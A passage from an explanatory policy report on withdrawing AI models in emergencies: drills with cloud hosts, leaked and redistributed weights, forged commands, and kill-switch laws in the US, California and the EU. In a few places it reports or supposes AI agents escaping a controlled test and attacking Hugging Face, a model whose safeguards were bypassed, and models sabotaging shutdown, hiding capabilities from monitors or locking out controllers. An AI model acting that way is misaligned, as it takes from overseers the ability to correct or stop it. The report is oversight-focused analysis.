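At least one commercial host kept the model too. OctoAI, a cloud company that ran open models, had put WizardLM-2 online just before Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* acknowledges the withdrawal and invites developers to try the model anyway, under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". A probe requesting WizardLM-2 by name might have returned an error even though OctoAI was running the model. OctoAI also had a partner, Vijil, run a toxicity test with 9,900 prompts. WizardLM-2 passed on 98.33% of them, compared with 89.46% for the Mixtral model it was built on. WizardLM-2 was probably no worse than models already on sale,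 but OctoAI, which was selling access to it, made that judgment without waiting for Microsoft.

The model stayed in circulation for more than two years. ModelsLab's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* (2026) lists 20 February 2026 as the date the host added it. In July 2026, the Hugging Face user alpindale was still offering a copy, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, with 9,808 downloads in the previous month. OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* shows that at least one provider served the model through OpenRouter until 18 November 2026, 31 months after the withdrawal. OpenRouter does not explain why this service ended, but falling demand for an old model seems likelier than a late response to Microsoft.

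Microsoft had a similar experience with VibeVoice-TTS, which turns text into long recordings with up to four speakers. It released the model on 25 August 2025 and began deleting it ten days later. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) says people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025), a page in the main public library of Python software, offers a backup of the code that an outsider made about two days before the deletion. It also preserves Microsoft's earlier promise to keep its code repository disabled until it was confident that such misuse was "no longer possible". Microsoft could hardly meet that condition because copies were already circulating, and its current statement omits it.

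By August 2026, a Hugging Face user was offering a copy of somebody else's copy of the deleted model. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* describes another copy, with the missing code restored, and a product called MAESTRO downloads its files from there. Microsoft's contracts and bills would not show that MAESTRO is a host. According to Hugging Face's *Mage-Flow*, an uploader reposted a third Microsoft model from a private archive in 2026, after the model had disappeared from Hugging Face. The licences of all three models allow anyone to redistribute them.

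Like withdrawal, milder measures fail when other people hold copies of the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that anyone with the weights can easily switch off filters and monitoring that run alongside the model. It also contrasts hosted models with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model that is downloaded over 3 million times a month and that OpenAI cannot recall.

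Hosts still matter for an open model, because few people own the hardware to run a large one. WizardLM-2 needs about four 80-gigabyte data-centre chips to run at full size. If every commercial host dropped a dangerous open model, casual users would lose access, but anyone who could afford the chips or make do with a compressed version could still run it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore stresses what developers do before release, when they can still decide to keep the weights private.

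### Stolen copies and sealed installations

Private weights can leak too. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of its models. Each outside company that holds the weights is another place somebody can take them from. A drill may show that a cloud platform can stop serving a model in 25 minutes, but not whether somebody stole a copy last year. If the thief runs the copy on a commercial cloud, that cloud can shut the account once somebody identifies it, but a shutdown command can't reach a copy on the thief's own machines.

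When a developer agrees to a private installation, it gives up control of the model there. BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon was running Claude in a controlled part of Amazon's Top Secret cloud, and that its staff used the model through software from the defence contractor Palantir. After a dispute over what the military could do with Claude, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage its systems. The Pentagon feared, among other things, that Anthropic could interfere with the model from outside.

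Anthropic said in a court filing that it can't manipulate Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it on classified networks (Associated Press, *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*, 2026). It also claimed that it can't see the deployed model and has no "kill switch" for it (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic had a legal interest in arguing this, but the government largely accepted it. At a hearing, the government's lawyer didn't dispute the point and instead raised concerns about future updates (S&P Global, *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*). The government also conceded that it had no evidence that Anthropic could install an update without the Pentagon's consent.

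The isolation that protects a customer's classified network from the developer would also block an emergency withdrawal command. The developer can list the installation, agree with the customer on who will switch it off, and ask for a signed report afterwards. But it can't send a probe into the network to check, so it would have to rely on the customer's report.

The Pentagon's move away from Claude was slow. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 10 September 2026, about six months after the designation, the Pentagon's chief technology officer confirmed that 90% of its classified AI workload had left Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted that work to continue and a court case was under way, so an emergency stop could be much faster, but Anthropic would have no independent way to time it.

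### A perfect score on a short list

A host missing from the list gets no command and no probe, so it can't fail the drill. This makes a perfect score easier to get with a less complete list. In the earlier example with twelve hosts, two clouds failed. If the developer had never listed those two, it would have scored ten out of ten, even though the same machines would still have been answering.

This gives a developer under pressure a reason not to look too hard for hosts. The developer can guard against that by fixing the list of hosts before the drill, recording how it searched for them, and letting an outsider add names. Any result should also include the estimate of missing hosts. The most serious omissions are hosts that have their own copy of the weights, because they keep access when other companies stop serving the model.

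### Where a drill is easier than an emergency

Even for the listed hosts, a developer that passes all twelve monthly drills in a year could still have a failure rate of about one in five. If each drill had a 22% chance of failing, twelve in a row would still pass about 5% of the time, since 0.78^12 ≈ 0.05. Applying that failure rate to a real emergency also assumes that the emergency is no harder than a drill.

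Advance notice makes a drill easier to pass, and a small advantage at each host can make a large difference across all of them. Suppose each of 20 hosts has a 99% chance of having a capable engineer available when it knows the date, and a 95% chance on an ordinary weekend night. The chance that all 20 have one available is 82% in the first case and 36% in the second. Unannounced drills narrow this gap, though hosts that have agreed to take part still know that a drill is coming sometime that month.

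Drills also tend to take place while everything else works. On 4 October 2021 a faulty maintenance command cut Facebook's data centres off from each other and from the internet for about six hours. Facebook had long run exercises in which it switched off a service, a data centre or a whole region, but it had never rehearsed losing the network that connected its data centres. That loss also disabled tools that its engineers would normally have used for repairs. Facebook did credit the exercises with helping it to bring its services back safely. A developer can make its own drills harder by banning the usual chat program or declaring the first contact at each host unreachable, but it can only simulate failures that somebody has thought of.

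A drill that uses a separate test channel does not reveal faults in the real one, such as an expired key. Using the real channel solves this, but a mistake in the drill can then withdraw the real model.

Staff also get better at the particular drill they practise. After ten rehearsals with the same stand-in, an engineer may have a saved command that removes it in seconds but still need an hour to work out the equivalent for the main model. Changing the stand-in, the region and the person on duty makes such shortcuts less useful. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had to be withdrawn together in June, so some drills should involve two models at once.

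### Hosts that hesitate or refuse

Hosts that volunteer for a drill have already decided to cooperate. In an emergency, a host may think the developer is overreacting or fear lawsuits from its own customers. OctoAI kept WizardLM-2 after learning that Microsoft had withdrawn it, and had no apparent duty to remove it. A host with a contract has more reason to comply, but developers usually enforce a contract by going to court or threatening to end the business relationship, and neither works within an hour.

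A careful host will also ask who is giving the order. In a drill, the developer sends the command with the agreed signature. A real command might come from a government agency that has no key, or from a developer whose systems are down. IT Brew raises the same question about companies that use AI, where either the software vendor or the customer's head of IT might claim the right to shut the system down. Hosts and developers can agree on a list of people authorized to give the order, including officials, and a drill can include an order from someone who isn't on the list.

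Even genuine orders can conflict. During the Pentagon dispute, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. According to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, halted that order and blocked the designation in March 2026. The next month, an appeals court in Washington declined to block the Pentagon's measures in a parallel case. Axios reported that the combined effect was to exclude Anthropic from new Pentagon contracts but let it keep working with other agencies.

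An engineer on a night shift could not have worked that out from the orders alone. A cloud platform serving several agencies would have needed a lawyer to decide which of them could keep the model. Developers can add a lawyer to each host's emergency contacts and rehearse a case in which a customer produces a court order, as a DigiCert customer did. The rehearsal can shorten the argument, but it can't show which order a court will uphold.

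### What the model has already done

Withdrawal stops a model from producing new output. Output that has already left the host can go on having effects.

| Before the stop | After the stop | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sends a payment instruction | The bank may still carry it out | The customer and its bank |
| An agent changes customer records | The wrong entries remain | The customer, from a backup |
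| An agent publishes code | Other people may have copied or installed it | The publisher and everyone who uses the code |
| An agent hands a job to another system | The other system may finish it | Whoever runs that system |
| The model explains how to make a weapon | The user still has the answer | Possibly the police |

The effects that remain after a shutdown can be expensive, as Knight Capital's losses show. By the time the firm stopped its faulty trading software, it had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, according to the SEC. Switching off the software didn't cancel those trades, and most of the work of limiting the damage came afterward.

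Gulf News recommends narrower permissions as the main protection, so that an agent that reviews invoices can't also release money or change a supplier's bank details. A customer can also delay payments for a few minutes, keep backups of records, and give each agent its own identity so that staff can later find everything it touched. Customers are responsible for these measures, but many seem unprepared even to shut an agent down. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security software, so it benefits from an alarming figure.

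The problem in the last row of the table has no technical remedy. If a model has already given someone dangerous instructions, a fast withdrawal can only stop it from answering later requests. Reducing the time to last host from 65 minutes to 20 does not change what happened in the days before anyone noticed the problem.

Whether a model might interfere with its own shutdown is a separate question, which a test of hosts does not answer.

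### Harm from the drills themselves

Withdrawing the real model, even briefly, interrupts service for its users. A provider that promises 99.9% availability can be down for almost nine hours a year, and a one-hour withdrawal every month would add up to twelve. Small companies would probably suffer most. Darren Guccione, head of the security firm Keeper Security, told ITPro that they are more likely to depend on the same few leading models, while large companies can spread their spending across many. Frequent drills therefore have to use a stand-in, despite its weaknesses.

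Frequent drills can also make hosts slower to respond. If a developer runs a drill every month and has a real emergency once in five years, 60 of every 61 withdrawal messages are drills. A cloud platform that hosts models from ten such developers would get 120 drill messages a year. An engineer who has learned that delaying a response does no harm may also delay in a real emergency. Although each extra drill tries the host's patience, stand-in drills are less vulnerable to this problem than ordinary alarms, because the engineer has to remove a model either way and the log shows how long it took.

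A drill can also trigger the real action it is meant to rehearse. On 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook an unannounced exercise for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The exercise's recorded message included both the word "exercise" and the sentence "This is not a drill." The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, partly because it had not prepared one. For a model withdrawal, the equivalent preparation is a signed "restore" command that staff can send immediately.

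### Forged commands

A channel that lets one message switch off a popular model on every host is worth attacking. A competitor could use it to sabotage a product launch, and a criminal could demand money not to use it. The Indian Express (2026) reports the concern that a software kill switch could make AI systems easier to hack, as critics earlier feared of smartphone kill switches.

In February 2013, intruders took over the alert equipment of several American television stations, which had kept the manufacturer's default passwords, and broadcast a warning that the dead were rising from their graves. Viewers could tell from its content that the warning was false, but an engineer who receives a properly signed order to withdraw a model has no such clue.

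The signatures and callbacks used in the drill stop simple forgeries. A developer can also require two people to sign, so that one stolen key or one angry employee isn't enough to issue the command. The command should stop only one model, leave the weights and customers' data alone, and be quick to reverse, so that a successful forgery would cause an outage rather than permanent damage. The restore command needs equal protection, or an attacker could bring back a dangerous model an hour after its withdrawal.

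All these checks take time. If finding a second signatory takes ten minutes, every real withdrawal starts ten minutes later. The host list is also a risk, because it contains the night-time phone numbers and exact controls that a forger would want. A detailed drill report adds to the risk by showing which hosts are slowest. Systems that stop when they lose contact with their controller can be halted without a forged command. OpenAI's Control Room works that way, so anyone who could knock it offline could halt the research jobs that depend on it.

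### The case against a universal switch

Many critics think the idea is unrealistic. Jason Rebholz, co-founder of the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal switch is "near impossible to implement today" and compared it to shutting down the internet worldwide. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point similarly told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and company networks and in data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down. The Indian Express adds that data centres have backup systems designed to keep work running through an outage.

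They are right about AI as a whole and about any model whose weights are public. WizardLM-2 was a single model whose developer acted within hours, yet people were still using it two years later. Some experts want to build the switch into chips instead, but The Indian Express notes that redesigning chips could take years.

These objections apply much less to a model whose weights stay with its developer and a few large clouds. The phones and laptops that use Fable 5 don't hold its weights, so the developer has to reach a few dozen hosts and their regions instead of millions of devices. Backup power doesn't help a user whose request is refused, although a gateway with a second route can help. In June 2026 Anthropic and its largest hosts apparently removed such a model worldwide, and no host is known to have refused.

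That is only one case, it involved a government order and cooperative companies, and nobody has published how long the last host took to stop the model. It supports the claim that known hosts can stop a model within hours, but it doesn't show that they would do so within one hour, or for a developer acting without a government order. Rebholz advises companies to control the agents they run and defend against everyone else's. A company can follow this advice and still benefit from a developer's ability to withdraw a model quickly.

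How much a withdrawal achieves also depends on what users can switch to. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites an August 2025 OpenAI test of practical biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. If the closed model had been withdrawn then, a determined person could still have downloaded most of the same capability. Both kinds of model have changed since, and one test doesn't show how they compare on other dangers. A closed model far ahead of the open ones is a better candidate for emergency withdrawal, because its users can't download an equal substitute.

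## What laws and proposals require, and who would check

So far, rehearsing a withdrawal is voluntary for developers. Several laws and proposals cover emergency shutdowns, but none of those compared here clearly requires a drill that includes hosts.

In July 2026, members of Congress Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. In November, a California state agency published recommendations for a state law, which Governor Gavin Newsom wants lawmakers to pass before he leaves office. California already has an AI safety law, SB 53, and Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission ask a developer to remove a model. The table gives the status of each measure at the start of December 2026.

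| Text | Must the capability exist? | Must anyone test it beforehand? | Does the duty reach hosts? | Who verifies? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July draft | Yes | No | Only hosts that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology | Department of Homeland Security, after an order | Introduced, not law |
| California's recommendations | Yes | Developers would have to demonstrate it | Unclear | Licensed outside organisations | Awaiting legislation |
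| SB 53 (California) | No | No | No | Nobody, for shutdown | In force |
| SB 1047 (California) | Yes | No explicit drill | Partly, through a duty on operators of large computing clusters | An outside auditor, yearly | Vetoed in 2024 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Not explicitly | No | The Commission's request goes to the developer | European Commission | In force |

### The House bill in detail

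The 13 July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would permanently require the largest AI companies to have the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the technology down. The secretary of homeland security would have to issue a rule to this effect within 90 days. The secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model or moving services that depend on it to an earlier version. The draft calls this a "deployment-corrections framework", a term O'Brien and colleagues used for their own measures in 2023.

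The draft also creates an emergency power. If the secretary determines that a serious incident has occurred, they can order the company to take any of these steps. The company would carry out the order itself, and the government would get no direct access to its servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. As soon as practicable, the company would have to do the following:

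- preserve the model's weights and operating records
- notify each operator and user of the order and how it might affect them, "to the extent practicable"
- confirm to the secretary that it has carried out the order.

The draft sets no time limit for the stop itself, so the secretary would have to put one in each order.

After the company confirms compliance, the department must verify it through an audit, operating data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. By then it would be too late to time the stop with probes, so an inspector could check whether a region is off but would need records to learn when it stopped. The draft requires the company that received the order to preserve its records, but Anthropic has no access to Bedrock's logs. The department could subpoena those logs from AWS, if AWS still had them.

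Preserving the weights would at least leave the developer a private copy to compare with a suspicious host's answers.

A company could pay up to $20 million a day for breaking the emergency rules and up to $2 million a day for other violations. It can ask the secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours and a federal appeals court to review it within 60 days, but the request to the secretary doesn't suspend the order.

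The draft doesn't require drills, and one of its exceptions weakens the incentive to run them. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This protects a company that runs a drill, finds that the command misses a region, and fixes the defect in time. But a company that never tests may not discover the defect until a real order arrives, and it would still have 30 days from then to correct it.

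### Would the bill have covered June 2026?

Supporters present the bill partly as a response to the June suspension. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" because no better power existed. But the emergency power in the July draft might not have applied in that case either.

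The secretary can issue an order only after a "covered incident", which the draft defines in four ways:

- Somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the technology down.
- The technology does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The technology hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
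- Control is lost, for example because the technology pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

In June the government acted on a report that researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. There were no known deaths or damage, and the model was following the researchers' instructions. The draft also excludes anything that happens in structured testing. Under the draft, a secretary who feared that criminals might use the same method would have had to wait for an incident or stretch the definition.

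The attack on Hugging Face in July fits better, because OpenAI's agents pursued a goal that nobody had given them. A company could still argue that the exclusion applies because the attack began during a cybersecurity test. The draft probably rules out that argument, because a test has to take place in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs.

### When a cloud platform would be covered

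The duties apply only to a "covered entity". A company is one if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It operates a covered technology, or a system that incorporates one.
- It makes that technology available to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year.

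A covered technology is an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. Fable 5 presumably qualifies.

AWS meets the first two conditions for any such model on Bedrock, since it runs the inference and sells access. Whether it meets the third depends on how the department reads "such technology". If the phrase means a single model, neither AWS nor Anthropic would have been covered for Fable 5 during the suspension, because the model came out in June 2026 and so brought in no revenue in 2025. If it means all of a company's covered AI systems together, Anthropic would qualify easily and the largest clouds probably would too. The second reading fits the bill's purpose better, though the first is closer to its grammar. The secretary could settle the question, because the draft lets the department revise both definitions every year.

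It is also unclear whether a cloud platform's "gross revenue" includes money it passes on to a model's developer. A platform that collects $800 million from customers for a model and passes on $600 million would be covered if the full $800 million counts as its revenue, but not if only the $200 million it keeps does.

Even on the broad reading, the threshold would leave out many hosts. In the invented drill with twelve hosts, if users spend $20 billion a year on the model, in proportion to each host's traffic, a host needs 2.5% of the traffic to reach $500 million. Six hosts qualify, including the developer's own API and chat app, and together they handle 93% of the traffic. The other six fall below the threshold, including Cloud D, which took almost seven hours to stop.

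The bill could still reach Cloud D indirectly. It requires a covered developer to be able to stop inference of a covered technology "of such covered entity", a phrase that Congress could clarify with a few words. If the phrase includes the developer's model wherever it runs, Anthropic would need a way to stop Fable 5 on every cloud, through either a technical control or a contract that the department accepts as a substitute. If it includes only the machines that the developer operates, Anthropic would have to be able to stop the model only on its own servers.

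The notice requirement has the widest reach because it covers every operator and user, whatever their revenue. But it only requires the developer to tell them about the order. A small cloud provider that received the notice and kept running the model would not obviously break this law, though it might break its contract.

### California's order and the advice that followed

On 18 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order asking state agencies and outside experts for advice on AI safety. The order did not itself require companies to install anything, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. It asked how the state could advance a "kill switch" for the most capable models, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). An independent organisation would verify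 "on an ongoing basis" that the switch works, so a single test would not be enough.

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that developers have verified procedures for shutting down their models. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes a duty to demonstrate the ability to shut down models in an emergency. That duty is closer to a drill than anything in the House bill. But a developer could demonstrate a shutdown on its own servers in a few minutes without contacting any cloud platform, so a bill would need to specify which hosts take part.

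UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that state officials could also order a halt themselves, on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. Unlike the House draft, the proposal would let them act before any incident has occurred. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the danger and lift the order once it has passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate what happened and update its guidance.

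None of this is law yet. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators return on 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly in January if they don't finish in time (Newsroom America, *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January*, 2026).

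Two laws that Newsom signed in September, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a framework for independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. The state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for the verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 to complete key work on the register, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. A shutdown duty that lawmakers passed this winter could therefore start before any licensed organisation exists to check it.

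California's current law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a document describing how they assess catastrophic risks and manage safety incidents, and to report critical incidents to the state. A developer could include a withdrawal procedure in that document, but SB 53 doesn't require it to have a working one.

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further by requiring developers of very expensive models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Its definition of a full shutdown covered models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so it probably would have left out a copy on someone else's cloud. A separate clause would have partly filled that gap by requiring operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources that certain customers used to train or run models. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused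 on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security about the rest. The House draft has the same focus.

### Withdrawal and recall in the EU

The AI Act distinguishes between "withdrawal" and "recall" of an AI system. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall means getting back, taking out of service or disabling a system that its users already have. The distinction comes from physical products, which can stay in use after shops stop selling them.

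The EU AI Act's definition of withdrawal fits hosted models badly, because customers need the host's machines for every answer. A company that stopped accepting new customers but kept serving existing ones could claim to have withdrawn the model. An emergency order under the act should therefore require both withdrawal and recall, or state that hosts must refuse all requests.

Article 93 allows the Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model, usually its developer, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before doing so, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which could prevent an unnecessary withdrawal but would take time. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August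 2026.

The article requires no drill and sets no time limit. It addresses the provider rather than the clouds and gateways that offer the model, so the provider would have to pass the request on. Article 92 could help the Commission check, since it lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and demand access through an API. Article 92 doesn't mention checks on a withdrawal, but a team with accounts at each host could send the probes.

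### The dispute over mandates

Supporters of the House bill point out that no federal law requires a developer to be able to stop its own model. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says advanced models "should never be deployed without a reliable off switch". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the bill to the brakes that let cars go fast. He expects customers to trust companies that can shut down their agents, and to buy more from them. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Voters probably found it easy to agree, since they were not asked to weigh the harm an outage could cause.

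Critics worry that a shutdown order would be disruptive and might not work. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that an order could interrupt businesses that depend on the model. An opinion article, Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), attributes the bill to science-fiction scenarios, such as an AI that locks its human controllers out of its servers. That scenario shows a limit of the capability duty, because the controllers would also lose access to a switch that runs on those servers. It is a weaker objection to withdrawing a hosted model, because a cloud platform can refuse requests to the model regardless of what the model does.

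The argument that a shutdown would cause disruption is harder to dismiss. The House draft and the Californian proposal both address it with graduated measures, and the House draft also requires the secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. But neither identifies which systems would fail. The risk of disruption is therefore a reason to test the power to order a shutdown as well as to limit it. If a hospital's software stops when its model does, officials would rather learn that from a planned exercise than from an emergency order.

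People also disagree about when officials should act. The Bureau of AI, a website for risk managers, complains in *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* that terms such as "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are judgments rather than measurements. The second phrase comes from the SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined on 19 November and which would add a federal power to stop dangerous models. Precise triggers are easier to apply at night, but they can miss dangerous cases, as the House draft's four definitions might have missed the June case. The website also calls a shutdown order that nobody can carry out a "paper control" and recommends a tabletop exercise followed by a live drill.

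The AI Kill Switch Act has some cross-party support in Congress, but Donald Trump opposes binding AI rules and could veto it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first. In the next Congress, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin sees signs that kill switches might attract such a majority, but is less sure of this than of support for other measures, such as tighter export controls.

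### What a drill clause could say

Lawmakers could add a drill to any of these texts by borrowing from the stock exchanges, whose designated firms attest each year to how they handled a test halt. A clause might read:

> Before first offering a covered technology to the public, and at least once a year afterwards, a developer shall use its emergency channel to order all hosts to withdraw a model. Within 48 hours, each host that runs the model shall attest when it received and authenticated the order, when it stopped answering in each region, and whether it ended open sessions and queued jobs. A host that could not complete a step shall name the step and, if known, the cause.

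The clause refers to "a model" so that the developer can use a harmless stand-in. It applies to every host that runs the model, regardless of revenue, so Cloud D would have to take part. The developer's contracts would cover gateways that only pass requests on and foreign hosts that the law can't reach. The short deadline follows the FCC's practice for alert tests of collecting the basic result first and the detailed explanation in a later form.

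Penalties should apply to a missing or false attestation rather than to an honest report of failure. The House draft's 30-day period for correcting defects would fit well, because the drill would establish when the defect was discovered. After 30 days the host would have to repeat the failed step.

A clause also has to specify who can see the results. Under the House draft, freedom-of-information laws would not cover the non-public information that companies submit. This would protect the phone numbers and weak points that an attacker would want, but it could also keep the public from learning, for example, that half the hosts had failed. The department could publish how many hosts took part, how many passed and how long the command took to reach the last host, and withhold names until the repairs are complete.

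The House bill would have the department publish, within 180 days of the bill becoming law, voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems. Those standards could describe a drill to test whether a shutdown command reaches every downstream host, though a voluntary drill would be weaker than a required one. Developers that want to reassure customers might follow the standards, but those whose commands are least likely to reach every host have the least reason to.

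### Who should check

Jason Goldman, one of the four experts who advised California, considers who verifies a laboratory's safety claims one of the hardest questions in the field, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). There are three main candidates for verifying a withdrawal.

| Who checks | What they can find | What they may miss |
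|---|---|---|
| The host, by attestation | Missed servers, queued jobs, the reason for a delay | Its own mistakes, and anything it prefers to hide |
| An outside auditor | Missing steps, altered logs, incomplete server lists | Faults that appear after the visit, and hosts that refuse access |
| A regulator, by sending probes | Hosts that still answer ordinary customers | Small leftovers, private installations, work already in progress |

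Attestation takes little effort and covers every host, and only the host can inspect all its machines. But a host can attest honestly and still be wrong, so someone else has to check at least some of the attestations.

Checking only a sample leaves a good chance of missing the errors. Suppose that two of 20 hosts wrongly attest that they have stopped, and a regulator probes k hosts chosen at random, with enough requests to expose any that still answer:

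chance of missing both = (20 − k)(19 − k) / (20 × 19)

If the regulator probes five hosts, it misses both errors 55% of the time, and if it probes ten, 24% of the time. Since one remaining host can keep a model available through a gateway, the regulator should probe every host, which software can do automatically and at little cost.

Staff and independence are harder to supply. The obvious American candidate is the Commerce Department's small centre for testing AI. Its budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, could cover a set of probes. But in November it had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research and had begun reporting informally to the White House, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The public would have less reason to trust the result if the White House had ordered the shutdown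 and could also influence the centre that checked whether it worked.

Companies usually pay the auditors who examine them, which creates a conflict of interest. Rif Saurous, of the testing organisation METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep on good terms with the laboratories. The state's advisers suggest that officials could assign auditors, rather than letting companies choose them, and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence. Auditors would also have to give regulators their unredacted findings.

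The bigger obstacle to checking a withdrawal is that auditors may be placed at the AI laboratories rather than at the hosts. Newsom's order included the option of placing them inside the laboratories, and an updated federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would reportedly guarantee them access there. An auditor at Anthropic could watch the command go out and read the replies, but could see no more of Bedrock's machines than Anthropic can. Checking the server list would require access to AWS, and to every other host with its own copy of the weights. A law could limit those visits to one a year per host, with probes used in the months between.
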